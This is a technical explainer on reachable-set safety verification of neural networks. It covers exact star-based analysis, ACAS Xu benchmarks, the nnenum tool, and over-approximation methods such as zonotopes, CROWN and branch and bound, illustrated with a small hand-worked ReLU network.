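# Reachable-set safety verification of neural networks

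## What a reachable set is and how it proves safety

Reachable-set verification is a way of proving that a neural network never produces a forbidden output for any input in a stated range. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove such a property or to find an input that breaks it. Here, the verifier computes a set containing every output the network can produce from that range and checks whether the set includes any forbidden outputs. If it doesn't, the property holds for every input in the range, including those nobody has tested.

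Interest in such proofs comes mainly from fields where a wrong output can do physical harm, such as aircraft collision avoidance, driver assistance and robotics. Engineers in these fields like neural networks because training can produce controllers that would be very hard to write by hand. But a trained network consists of thousands or millions of numbers that no person can read as a set of rules. In *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) observed that this opacity confined neural networks to systems with the lowest safety integrity levels, which are engineering standards' grades for how dependable a safety function must be.

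Proofs require more computation as networks grow. One way to reduce the computation is to analyse a proxy model, a smaller or simpler model that takes the place of the original. A proof about the proxy applies to the original only under certain conditions, which must be stated carefully. The definitions below apply to both models.

### The network as a function

A feedforward network is a function f that turns a list of input numbers x into a list of output numbers y by sending them through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function σ to the result:

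zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where z₀ = x and the last z is y.

Once training has fixed the weights and biases, f is an ordinary mathematical function, so the same input always gives the same output. The most important activation function in this field is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no activation function and outputs its weighted sums.

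Apart from the ReLUs, the network only multiplies and adds. As long as no neuron switches between its two modes, the whole network is a linear function and its outputs are easy to predict. Verification is difficult because neurons can switch.

A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

For the input (0.5, 0.25), the first neuron outputs 0.75, the second outputs 0.25, and the network outputs 1. For (−0.5, 0.25), both sums are negative, so both neurons and the network output 0.

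### The three sets and the safety test

The input set X contains the inputs for which we want to prove a property. It is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For the small network, let both x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], so X is a square.

The output reachable set is the set of all outputs that the network produces from X:

Y = {f(x) : x in X}.

The unsafe set U contains the outputs that the safety property forbids. The network is safe for X exactly when Y and U have no point in common. Suppose the property for the small network is y ≤ 2.5. Then U contains all numbers above 2.5, and the network is safe if no point of the square gives an output in that range. Over the square, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2. Each neuron is therefore unstable, meaning that its input is positive at some points of X and negative at others, and no single linear formula covers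 the whole square.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), states the same test as an implication that if x is in X, then f(x) is in the set of allowed outputs. This form fits many properties that have little to do with physical safety. For an image classifier, X can be all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and the allowed outputs are those in which the right label scores higher than every other label. A proof then shows that no alteration within ε can change the label. Verifiers mostly use input and output sets with flat sides, because linear inequalities can describe them. This loses little generality, since a finite number of flat-sided pieces can approximate any closed and bounded shape as closely as needed.

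A proof covers only inputs in the set X, so it does not guarantee safe outputs for inputs outside X.

### Why tests do not settle the question

The obvious alternative is to run the network on many inputs and look at the outputs. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and three ReLU neurons:

y = 10000·ReLU(x − 0.5003) − 20000·ReLU(x − 0.5005) + 10000·ReLU(x − 0.5007).

A network with one input x between 0 and 1 can output zero everywhere except between 0.5003 and 0.5007, where its output rises to 2 and falls back to zero. An engineer who tests x at every multiple of 0.001 from 0 to 1 runs 1,001 tests and gets zero every time. A thousand random inputs would miss the spike about two-thirds of the time. A fine enough grid would find it, but the engineer can't tell from the test results how fine the grid has to be. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of inputs,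 and the same spacing over five inputs takes about 10¹⁵ tests.

The weights in this example are contrived, but researchers have repeatedly seen trained networks react wrongly to slight changes in inputs that they otherwise handle well. Tests prove safety only when combined with a limit on how far the output can move between tested points, and computing that limit is itself a verification problem. In their paper on output reachable set estimation, Xiang, Tran and Johnson compute such a limit, which they call maximum sensitivity, around each simulated input.

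A cleverer search can still miss bad inputs, so its failure to find one does not prove safety. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which starts from some input and moves it step by step in the direction that makes the output worse, without leaving X. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a yearly contest that runs verifiers on common problems. One set of problems, SoundnessBench, includes properties whose violations its designers hid from searches of this kind. Of the 60 problems, the verifier α,β-CROWN found valid violating inputs for 45, PyRAT for 7, and CORA for none. Treating CORA's failure to find a bad input as evidence of safety would have given the wrong answer on at least 45 problems.

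### Enclosures and their asymmetry

The exact set Y is usually hard to compute because every unstable neuron can split the calculation into further cases. Most verifiers instead compute an over-approximation Ỹ, a set that contains all of Y and possibly more. Xiang, Tran and Johnson prove as a lemma that if Ỹ does not overlap the unsafe set, the network is safe, because Y lies inside Ỹ.

An enclosure that overlaps the forbidden values does not prove that the network is unsafe. Suppose a network's outputs over X fill the interval from 1 to 4, and the property is y ≤ 5. The enclosure [0, 4.5] proves the property. The enclosure [0, 6] is also correct, but it overlaps the forbidden values above 5 only because of the approximation. If the property were y ≤ 3, the network would violate it, and [0, 6] would again overlap the forbidden values. The overlap alone therefore does not show whether the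 network violates the property.

A tighter enclosure is more useful. The set of all real numbers encloses the reachable set of every one-output network, but it proves nothing about any of them. Xiang, Tran and Johnson measure tightness by the Hausdorff distance between the enclosure Ỹ and the reachable set Y, which is the largest distance from a point in Ỹ to Y.

The outputs of a finite number of tests form an under-approximation of Y, a set that lies inside Y. If any of these outputs is unsafe, the network is unsafe, but if all of them are safe, other outputs in Y could still be unsafe.

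| Computed set | Does not meet the unsafe set | Meets the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation (contains Y) | Property proved | Nothing follows |
| Exact set Y | Property proved | Property violated |
| Under-approximation (lies inside Y) | Nothing follows | Property violated |

Verifiers therefore often combine enclosures with simulation. The tool NNV (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) first computes an enclosure. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, NNV runs simulations from X to look for a real violation, and it returns "unknown" if it finds none.

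### Sound, complete, and the three answers

A verifier can return one of three answers. "Proved" means that no input in X leads to an unsafe output. A counterexample is a specific input in X whose output is unsafe. "Unknown" covers every other case, including an enclosure that was too loose, a search that found nothing, and a run that reached its time limit.

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the network is safe. Liu and colleagues split completeness into two requirements, that the verifier never returns "unknown" and that every violation it reports is real, and they list termination after finitely many steps separately. The requirement that violations be real matters because some programs report a violation as soon as an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, which may be a false alarm, as shown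 above. Here, such an overlap counts as "unknown" until someone finds an input that produces an unsafe output.

Soundness is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Completeness is of little use if the verifier takes years to reach an answer, so many verifiers give it up for speed and accept some "unknown" answers. Researchers do not willingly give up soundness, because a false "proved" is the one error that could put a dangerous network into service.

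The scoring rules of VNN-COMP reflect these priorities. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply its counterexample, which the organisers can check by running the network once on that input. A proof of safety is much harder to check, and the organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the contest.

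Papers differ in their vocabulary. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use "sound" in the logician's sense, in which both positive and negative answers must be correct. Their program searches for a violation, so it reports "satisfiable" when it has found a bad input and "unsatisfiable" when none exists. In a results table, "unsatisfiable" therefore means that the network satisfies the safety property being checked.

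### Where the method comes from

Reachability analysis is older than its use on neural networks. In the study of dynamical systems, it is used to find which states a system can enter from a given set of starting states. For example, it can give the possible temperatures of a room after an hour if the room starts between 18 and 20 degrees and the heater follows a known rule. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes the same analysis in software checking, where it can show, for example, that a program with several parallel processes never reaches a deadlock, in which each process waits for another.

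The layers of a network can be treated as time steps. The set of values that leaves one layer is the set that enters the next, so a method that tracks a set of states through time can, with some adaptation, track a set of inputs through the network. Xiang, Tran and Johnson made this adaptation in 2017. The maximum-sensitivity paper, from August, covers networks with any activation function that never decreases. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017), from December, shows how to compute the exact set for ReLU networks as a union of flat-sided pieces. When a network controls a physical system, the reachable set again describes the system's states at a moment in time. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) includes a lemma that an enclosure of the states reachable during a time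 interval is enough to prove safety for that interval.

Other researchers worked on the same question without computing output sets. Katz and colleagues credit Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella with a 2010 approach that replaced smooth activation functions with piecewise linear approximations and refined them whenever a false counterexample turned up. It could handle at most 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex, published a few months before the first of the reachable-set papers, extends a standard linear programming algorithm to search directly for an input that violates the safety property. Liu and colleagues sort the field's methods into reachability, optimisation and search, and note that many verifiers combine them.

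### The standard example: ACAS Xu

Researchers have tested most of these methods on a case that Katz and colleagues introduced, based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had computed good manoeuvres in advance and stored them in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained an early prototype made of 45 small neural networks that together take less than 3 megabytes.

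Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and its advice is the option with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

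An earlier certification effort for the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, since a fault could lie between the simulated cases, and wrote ten properties to prove instead. The third, a typical one, states that "clear of conflict" is never the best-scoring advice if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The input set is a box in five dimensions: a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an angle within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, a heading almost exactly opposite, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. The unsafe set is all score lists in which the first score is the lowest.

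Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tried it. The eighth property requires the network to either repeat its previous advice or clear the conflict when vertical separation is large and that advice was "weak left". Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The lookup table disagreed with the network there, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. The seventh property covers almost the whole input range of one network, and Reluplex ran out of time on it, leaving the answer unknown even though the method is complete in theory.

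The third property also shows how loose enclosures can leave safe networks unproved. Tran and colleagues checked it on all 45 networks, and exact methods found that 42 satisfy it and 3 do not. The best over-approximate method in NNV proved 29 and left 16 unknown, so 13 of the unknowns were safe networks whose enclosures were too large. A coarser enclosure proved only 2 and left 43 unknown. The 3 violations must come from the networks that Katz and colleagues had left out, because Reluplex had proved all the others. Those networks apply when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least a minute from losing vertical separation. Repeating that advice is probably reasonable there, so the violations may reflect a property written too broadly rather than a failure of the networks.

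ACAS Xu is no longer a hard problem. The first verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. VNN-COMP 2026 included 186 questions about the networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered every question, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

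## Computing the exact reachable set

A program can compute the exact output reachable set of a ReLU network because the input space divides into regions on which the network is an affine function. An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The running time of the exact computation can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

### One affine formula per region

For any input, each ReLU neuron is either on, because the sum that enters it is positive, or off. The list of these states is the input's activation pattern. For all inputs with the same pattern, a neuron that is on multiplies its sum by 1 and a neuron that is off multiplies it by 0. With one hidden layer, the output is

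f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. For a given D, this is an affine function of x. Further layers only add more matrices to the product.

The inputs that share a pattern form a polyhedron. In the first layer, the sum that enters a neuron is affine in x, so requiring the neuron to be on or off imposes one linear inequality, which restricts x to a half-space (one side of a flat boundary). Given the first layer's pattern, the sums in the second layer are also affine in x and add more half-spaces, and the same holds for every later layer given the patterns before it. The region is the part of the input set that lies in all of these half-spaces.

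A network with N ReLU neurons has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns, so the number of regions is finite. The network is affine on each region, and an affine function maps a polyhedron to a polyhedron. The exact reachable set is therefore a finite union of polyhedra, one for each pattern that occurs in the input set. Xiang and colleagues proved this one layer at a time in a December 2017 paper. They showed that a ReLU layer turns a union of polyhedra into another union of polyhedra, so a program can repeat this step for each layer up to the output.

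### Star sets

Xiang and colleagues stored each polyhedron as a list of inequalities, which slows one of the necessary operations. Two years later, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues switched to star sets in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. Bak and Duggirala had already used star sets to analyse linear systems.

A star set, or star, has three parts: a centre c, a list of basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and a set of linear constraints Cα ≤ d on m coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. It represents the set

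{c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d}.

Any bounded polyhedron {x : Ax ≤ b} can be written as a star whose centre is the origin, whose basis vectors are the unit vectors, and whose constraints are Aα ≤ b. The coefficients α of this starting star are the input values.

To apply an affine map x → Wx + b to a star, a program replaces the centre c with Wc + b and each basis vector vᵢ with Wvᵢ, and leaves the constraints unchanged. To intersect the star with a half-space h·x ≤ g, it substitutes x = c + Vα, where the columns of V are the basis vectors. This adds the constraint (hV)α ≤ g − h·c on the coefficients α and leaves the centre and basis vectors unchanged.

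With a plain list of inequalities Ax ≤ b, a cut is just as easy, but an affine map is harder. If W is invertible, the program can substitute its inverse into the inequalities. Most layers have no inverse because they change the number of dimensions, and turning a neuron off has no inverse either because it flattens the set in one direction. In these cases, the program has to eliminate variables, or find the corners of the polyhedron, map them and work out the new inequalities. There can be far more corners than inequalities. For example, a box in 50 dimensions has 100 sides but 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵. Storing the corners instead of the inequalities makes the map easy, but a cut creates new corners that the program must find.

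A zonotope is a star in which each coefficient varies independently between −1 and 1. An affine map turns a zonotope into another zonotope, but cutting a zonotope usually leaves a shape that is not one.

| Representation | Affine map | Cut by a half-space | Range of one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | Costly in high dimensions | One more inequality | Linear program |
| Corners | Map each corner | Costly, new corners to find | Compare the corners |
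| Zonotope | Matrix multiplication | Usually no longer a zonotope | Simple sum |
| Star | Matrix multiplication | One more constraint | Linear program |

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. The linear programs for stars also stay small. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so every star in the exact analysis has five coefficients, even in a layer of 50 neurons. Each ReLU neuron adds at most one constraint.

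### The splitting algorithm

Exact analysis passes stars through the network one layer at a time.

1. The program writes the input set as a star.
2. At each layer, it applies the weights and biases to every star it holds.
3. For each neuron i in the layer, it solves two linear programs to find the lowest value l and the highest value u of coordinate i in the star. If l ≥ 0, the star stays as it is. If u ≤ 0, the program sets entry i of the centre and of every basis vector to zero. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable and the program splits the star in two. It adds the constraint that coordinate i is at least 0 to one copy. It adds the opposite constraint to the other copy and sets coordinate i to zero there.
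4. After the last layer, it adds the inequalities of the unsafe set to each star's constraints and uses a linear program to check whether any coefficients satisfy all of them. If no star has such coefficients, the network is safe. Otherwise the coefficients give an input that violates the property.

Both copies contain the points where coordinate i is exactly zero, but this doesn't change the result because the ReLU outputs zero there in either case. No step adds or loses any outputs, so the method is sound and complete, apart from rounding errors.

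### The small network solved exactly

The small network from the first section computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for inputs in [−1, 1]. The starting star has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and constraints −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. The first layer's weights turn the basis vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each point in the star now has the form (α₁ + α₂, α₁ − α₂).

Both neurons are unstable, so the program begins by splitting the star at the first one. The copy with α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 keeps its basis vectors. In the copy with α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, the first entry of each basis vector becomes zero, leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1). The second neuron's sum, α₁ − α₂, still ranges from −2 to 2 in each copy, so the program splits both copies again.

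The output layer adds the two coordinates. The coefficients α₁ and α₂ were initially the inputs x₁ and x₂, so the results can be written in terms of x₁ and x₂.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Part of the square | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 2x₁ | [0, 2] |
| On | Off | x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | x₁ + x₂ | [0, 2] |
| Off | On | x₂ ≤ −\|x₁\| | x₁ − x₂ | [0, 2] |
| Off | Off | x₁ ≤ −\|x₂\| | 0 | {0} |

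The four parts are the triangles formed by the square's diagonals. The union of the output ranges is [0, 2], which is the exact reachable set, so the property y ≤ 2.5 holds. The linear programs in step 4 give the same result. For example, with both neurons on, an output above 2.5 would require 2α₁ > 2.5, or α₁ > 1.25, but the constraints limit α₁ to 1.

Each neuron can output as much as 2, but they can't both do so for the same input, since the first reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). The star represents this constraint because both coordinates depend on the same coefficients.

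### Finding every violating input

The program can also use the shared coefficients to trace unsafe outputs back to their inputs. Every output star has the same coefficients as the input star, with extra constraints. Adding the inequalities of the unsafe set to an output star leaves exactly the coefficient values that lead through that star to an unsafe output. Combining these constraints with the centre and basis vectors of the input star gives the corresponding inputs. Tran and colleagues prove that the union of these input sets over all output stars contains every violating input and no others.

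Suppose the property for the small network were y ≤ 1.5. With both neurons on, the violating inputs satisfy 2x₁ > 1.5, which gives the strip x₁ > 0.75 within the triangle x₁ ≥ |x₂|. With only the first neuron on, the condition x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 gives a small triangle next to the corner (1, 1). With only the second on, there is a matching triangle next to (1, −1). With both off, there are no violations. The three pieces have a total area of 0.5625, about 14% of the square's area of 4.

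Tran and colleagues also built the complete set of violating inputs for an ACAS Xu network. They had already computed the network's reachable set for the third property, which consisted of 421 stars, and they checked it against a made-up property that forbade certain combinations of the "clear of conflict" and "strong right" scores. Sixty of the stars reached the unsafe set, and building the set of violating inputs took about one second. They suggest using such sets to produce training examples for a more robust network. The test was fast because it reused the reachable set, which depends only on the network and the input set and so can be checked against many properties. Reluplex, by contrast, has to search again for each property.

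### The 2019 experiments on ACAS Xu

Tran and colleagues compared their exact star method with Reluplex and with an earlier method that used polyhedra in other forms. They tested 17 combinations of a network and one of the first three ACAS Xu properties, all safe. They used an Amazon cloud machine with 96 processor cores and 384 GB of memory. Each of the two reachable-set methods had 90 cores, but Reluplex did not run in parallel. The time limit was one hour for the polyhedron method and 24 hours for Reluplex.

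The star method was on average 18.9 times faster than Reluplex (range 4 to 62). Much of this advantage came from running on many cores. On one problem, Reluplex took 653 seconds, while the star method took 790 seconds on one core, 80 on 10 cores and 31 on 90. Cores can process separate stars at the same time because the stars do not depend on each other, but the test does not show that the star method does less computation in total.

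The comparison with the polyhedron method is more informative about stars themselves, because both methods used the same 90 cores and split the input set in the same way. The polyhedron method did not finish within an hour on 7 of the 17 problems, and the star method was on average more than 70 times faster. The star method spent about 95% of its time building the reachable set and the rest checking it against the unsafe set.

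The exact method did much worse on image classifiers. Tran and colleagues trained five networks to recognise handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels, then looked for the largest change per pixel under which they could prove that one image keeps its label. For the smallest network, with 140 neurons, the exact method proved this for changes of up to 0.0058 on a normalised scale before it ran out of memory. For the other four, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it reached the one-hour time limit.

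### How many pieces there can be

Each unstable neuron can double the number of stars, so k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ stars. The small network reaches this limit with 2² = 4. In the worst case, all N neurons are unstable, and Tran and colleagues show that verification then amounts to solving 2ᴺ linear programs, each with as many variables as the input star has coefficients. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so its worst case is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear programs. The general verification problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in every case.

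But most patterns never occur. Over a small input set, many neurons stay on or off throughout, and each split leaves smaller pieces in which more neurons are stable. Having few inputs also limits the number of patterns. Each neuron in the first layer divides the input space along one flat boundary. With five inputs, 50 such neurons can create at most about 2.4 million regions, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of on and off. For whole networks, *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) cites a result by Hanin and Rolnick that bounds the expected number of regions by an exponential in the number of inputs or the number of neurons, whichever is smaller. This probably explains much of the difference between the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, and the digit classifiers, which have 784.

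*Hybrid zonotopes* can postpone the growth. They have additional coefficients that can take only two values, so a single set can represent many pieces at once. According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the size of this representation grows only in proportion to the number of unstable neurons. The safety check then becomes the difficult step, because a solver has to search through combinations of the two-valued coefficients.

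### Path enumeration in nnenum

Each star at the output corresponds to one path through the network, meaning one activation pattern that occurs in the input set. The tool nnenum, written mainly by Stanley Bak, enumerates these paths. In its exact mode it follows the same paths as the original star method, but runs faster because it does less work on each. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) tested the changes that reduce this work one at a time on 180 problems, the first four ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks. They used a six-core laptop and a limit of ten minutes per problem.

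The original method takes all stars through one layer before starting the next. nnenum takes one star all the way to the output before returning to the others, so on an unsafe network it can often find a violation early and stop. It also stores fewer stars. Changing the order raised the number of problems solved within the limit from about 90 to about 120.

Most of the remaining time was spent on the linear programs that test the neurons' signs. nnenum reduces their number by keeping one concrete point with each star. If the point has a positive value at a neuron, the neuron can be on, and a single linear program for the lowest value shows whether it can also be off. nnenum also keeps a zonotope that encloses the star. nnenum can compute the zonotope's range at a neuron with a simple sum, and if that range does not cross zero, the neuron is stable and needs no linear program. With both changes,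 nnenum solved about 145 problems.

After a split, nnenum shrinks the zonotope to fit the smaller star more closely, which lets it skip more linear programs. It also tests all the neurons in a layer before splitting on any, because a neuron that is stable in a star remains stable in every piece of it. With these improvements and 12 parallel threads, nnenum solved all 180 problems, each in less than ten minutes.

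Run time depends heavily on the implementation. On the ninth ACAS Xu property, nnenum and the exact mode of NNV both followed 338,600 paths, but nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV took 12,576. The seventh property, on which Reluplex had run out of time, was harder because its input set is so large. nnenum followed hundreds of millions of paths over about 99 minutes before it found a violation.

Pure enumeration also takes as much computation for easy properties as for hard ones. The first ACAS Xu property forbids a "clear of conflict" score above 1,500. On one network the score never exceeds 1, so even a very rough estimate would prove the property, but the exact method still follows every path. Neurify, which starts with rough enclosures and refines them only where necessary, was faster on every network for this property.

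Later versions of nnenum avoid many of the paths by using enclosures in a similar way. According to the abstract of *nnenum* (2021), the tool first tries fast over-approximations and splits neurons only when these fail to prove the property. If the enclosure of a star's outputs does not overlap the unsafe set, every path that starts from that star is safe, and nnenum need not follow them individually. For the small network and the property y ≤ 5, for example, knowing that each neuron outputs at most 2 is enough to prove the property without splitting. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, nnenum splits the star and tries again on the pieces. The method remains complete because, in the worst case, it keeps splitting until no unstable neurons are left.

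Combining enclosures with splitting in the most obvious way made nnenum slower. Errors from an enclosure in one layer carry over into the next, where they make more neurons appear unstable and cause more errors. Bak therefore had to tune when the tool uses enclosures and when it splits. According to Bak's notes to *nnenum*, it was the only tool at the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, to verify all the ACAS Xu problems, and it verified each in under 10 seconds.

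## Enclosing the reachable set by over-approximation

A verifier can avoid splitting unstable neurons by replacing each one with a simpler relation that contains it. For each input z, the relation allows a range of outputs that includes the ReLU's single output h, so the result is an over-approximation.

The small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], shows how much excess each replacement adds. Its exact output range is [0, 2], and the property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. The inputs to the two neurons are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

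### Intervals

The enclosure that takes the least computation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, so each neuron outputs a value in [0, 2], and the sum of the two outputs lies in [0, 4].

The two neurons never reach 2 together, so no input produces 4. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats every quantity as independent. For a between 0 and 1, for example, it gives a − a the range [−1, 1]. It loses precision again at every layer, so the bounds can become useless in deep networks.

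### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a star whose coefficients each vary independently between −1 and 1. It preserves the dependencies between values that pass through weighted sums. In the small network, the first two coefficients are x₁ and x₂.

A ReLU does not map a zonotope to a zonotope, so the program encloses it with a straight line plus an error. For an unstable neuron whose input lies between l and u, the line has slope u/(u − l), and the error gets a new coefficient e between −1 and 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, this gives

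h₁ = z₁/2 + 1/2 + e₁/2,

and the same formula with z₂ and e₂ for h₂. For each z, the formula allows every h in a band from z/2 to z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

y = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2,

which ranges over [−1, 3]. The input x₂ has cancelled out, and this lowers the upper limit from 4 to 3. The lower limit is worse than the interval result because the band extends below zero, where a ReLU never goes.

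A verifier can use both results. Every output lies in [0, 4] and in [−1, 3], so it lies in [0, 3].

### The triangle relaxation

The smallest convex set that contains the graph of a ReLU between l and u is a triangle with these three sides:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). For l = −2 and u = 2, it gives the bound h ≤ z/2 + 1.

Approximate star methods use this triangle to keep a single star at an unstable neuron instead of splitting it. They add one coefficient for the neuron's output and the triangle's three inequalities to the star's constraints. For the small network, adding the neurons' upper bounds gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, and both neurons' outputs are at least 0. A linear program therefore finds the range [0, 3].

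| Enclosure | Outputs allowed for input z | Area for l = −2, u = 2 | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 ≤ h ≤ u | 8 | [0, 4] |
| Zonotope | uz/(u − l) ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) | 4 | [−1, 3] |
| Triangle | max(0, z) ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) | 2 | [0, 3] |
| Exact | h = max(0, z) | 0 | [0, 2] |

None of the three enclosures proves y ≤ 2.5. The triangle relaxation fails at the input (1, 0), where each neuron receives and outputs 1, but the relaxation allows each to output 1.5.

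The triangle is already the tightest convex shape for a single neuron, so the remaining error comes from treating the neurons separately. Together, they satisfy h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1. The two sides are equal at all four corners of the square, and y is convex, so it cannot exceed the linear right side anywhere inside the square. This one inequality would prove y ≤ 2 without splitting. Some verifiers search for such joint constraints, but large networks have far too many groups of neurons to try them all.

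### Linear bound propagation

Approximate stars require solving linear programs with an extra variable for every unstable neuron, which is slow on large networks. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), avoids these programs by enclosing the output between two linear functions of the inputs, whose extremes over a box are easy to compute.

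CROWN keeps two lines for each unstable ReLU. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line is h ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The program then works backwards from the output:

1. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer: y = h₁ + h₂.
2. It replaces each h with a line. For an upper limit on y, it uses the upper line where h has a positive weight and the lower line where the weight is negative. This gives y ≤ z₁/2 + z₂/2 + 2.
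3. It replaces each z with the weighted sum that produces it, which gives y ≤ x₁ + 2.
4. In a deeper network, it repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the inputs. It then takes the largest value over the input box, which is 3.

The backward order matters because x₂ cancels in step 3, before the program takes any limits. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compare the procedure to backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in training, and say it takes about as long to run.

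For the lower limit, the same steps give y ≥ α₁z₁ + α₂z₂. The smallest value of the right-hand side over the square is −2 times the larger of the two α's. It is −2 if both are 1, −1 if both are ½, and 0 if both are 0. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a correct lower limit, so the program can search for the highest one and stop after any number of steps. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this search with gradient steps that adjust the slopes and keep them between 0 and 1, a method now known as α-CROWN.

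The slopes also affect later layers, because each neuron's l and u come from the same backward procedure, with that neuron treated as the output. Suppose the small network fed y into a further neuron, ReLU(−y − 0.5). With α = ½ in the first layer, the lower limit on y is −1, so the new neuron's input could be as high as 0.5 and the neuron appears unstable. With α = 0, its input is at most −0.5, which proves that the neuron is always off.

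A linear program cannot make this improvement because it needs fixed values of l and u to build its triangles. If these limits are fixed, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's answer. Xu and colleagues showed that α-CROWN can do better than a linear program built from the initial limits when the slopes can also tighten those limits. The upper limit of 3 for the small network does not change, however, because its calculation uses no lower line.

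### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, which nnenum also uses, splits only where an enclosure is too loose. After splitting on a neuron, the program bounds the two cases separately, drops any it has proved, and splits the rest again. The search ends when no cases are left or the program finds a counterexample.

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x₁ + 2 | 3 | Split on x₁ + x₂ |
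| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 | Split on x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 | Proved |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | Proved |

When x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first neuron is off and y equals h₂, which is at most 2. The second neuron is still unstable, but the proof does not need to split it. The proof covers the square with three cases instead of the exact method's four, and y ≤ 2 in each.

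The saving is small on this network, and the program computed five bounds to achieve it. The saving grows quickly with the number of neurons that the proof can leave unsplit.

Which neuron the program splits affects how many cases it has to examine. One common rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. A more careful rule, filtered smart branching, computes quick bounds for the best few candidates before choosing. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the two rules on a classifier of small colour photographs and found that filtered smart branching reduced the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000.

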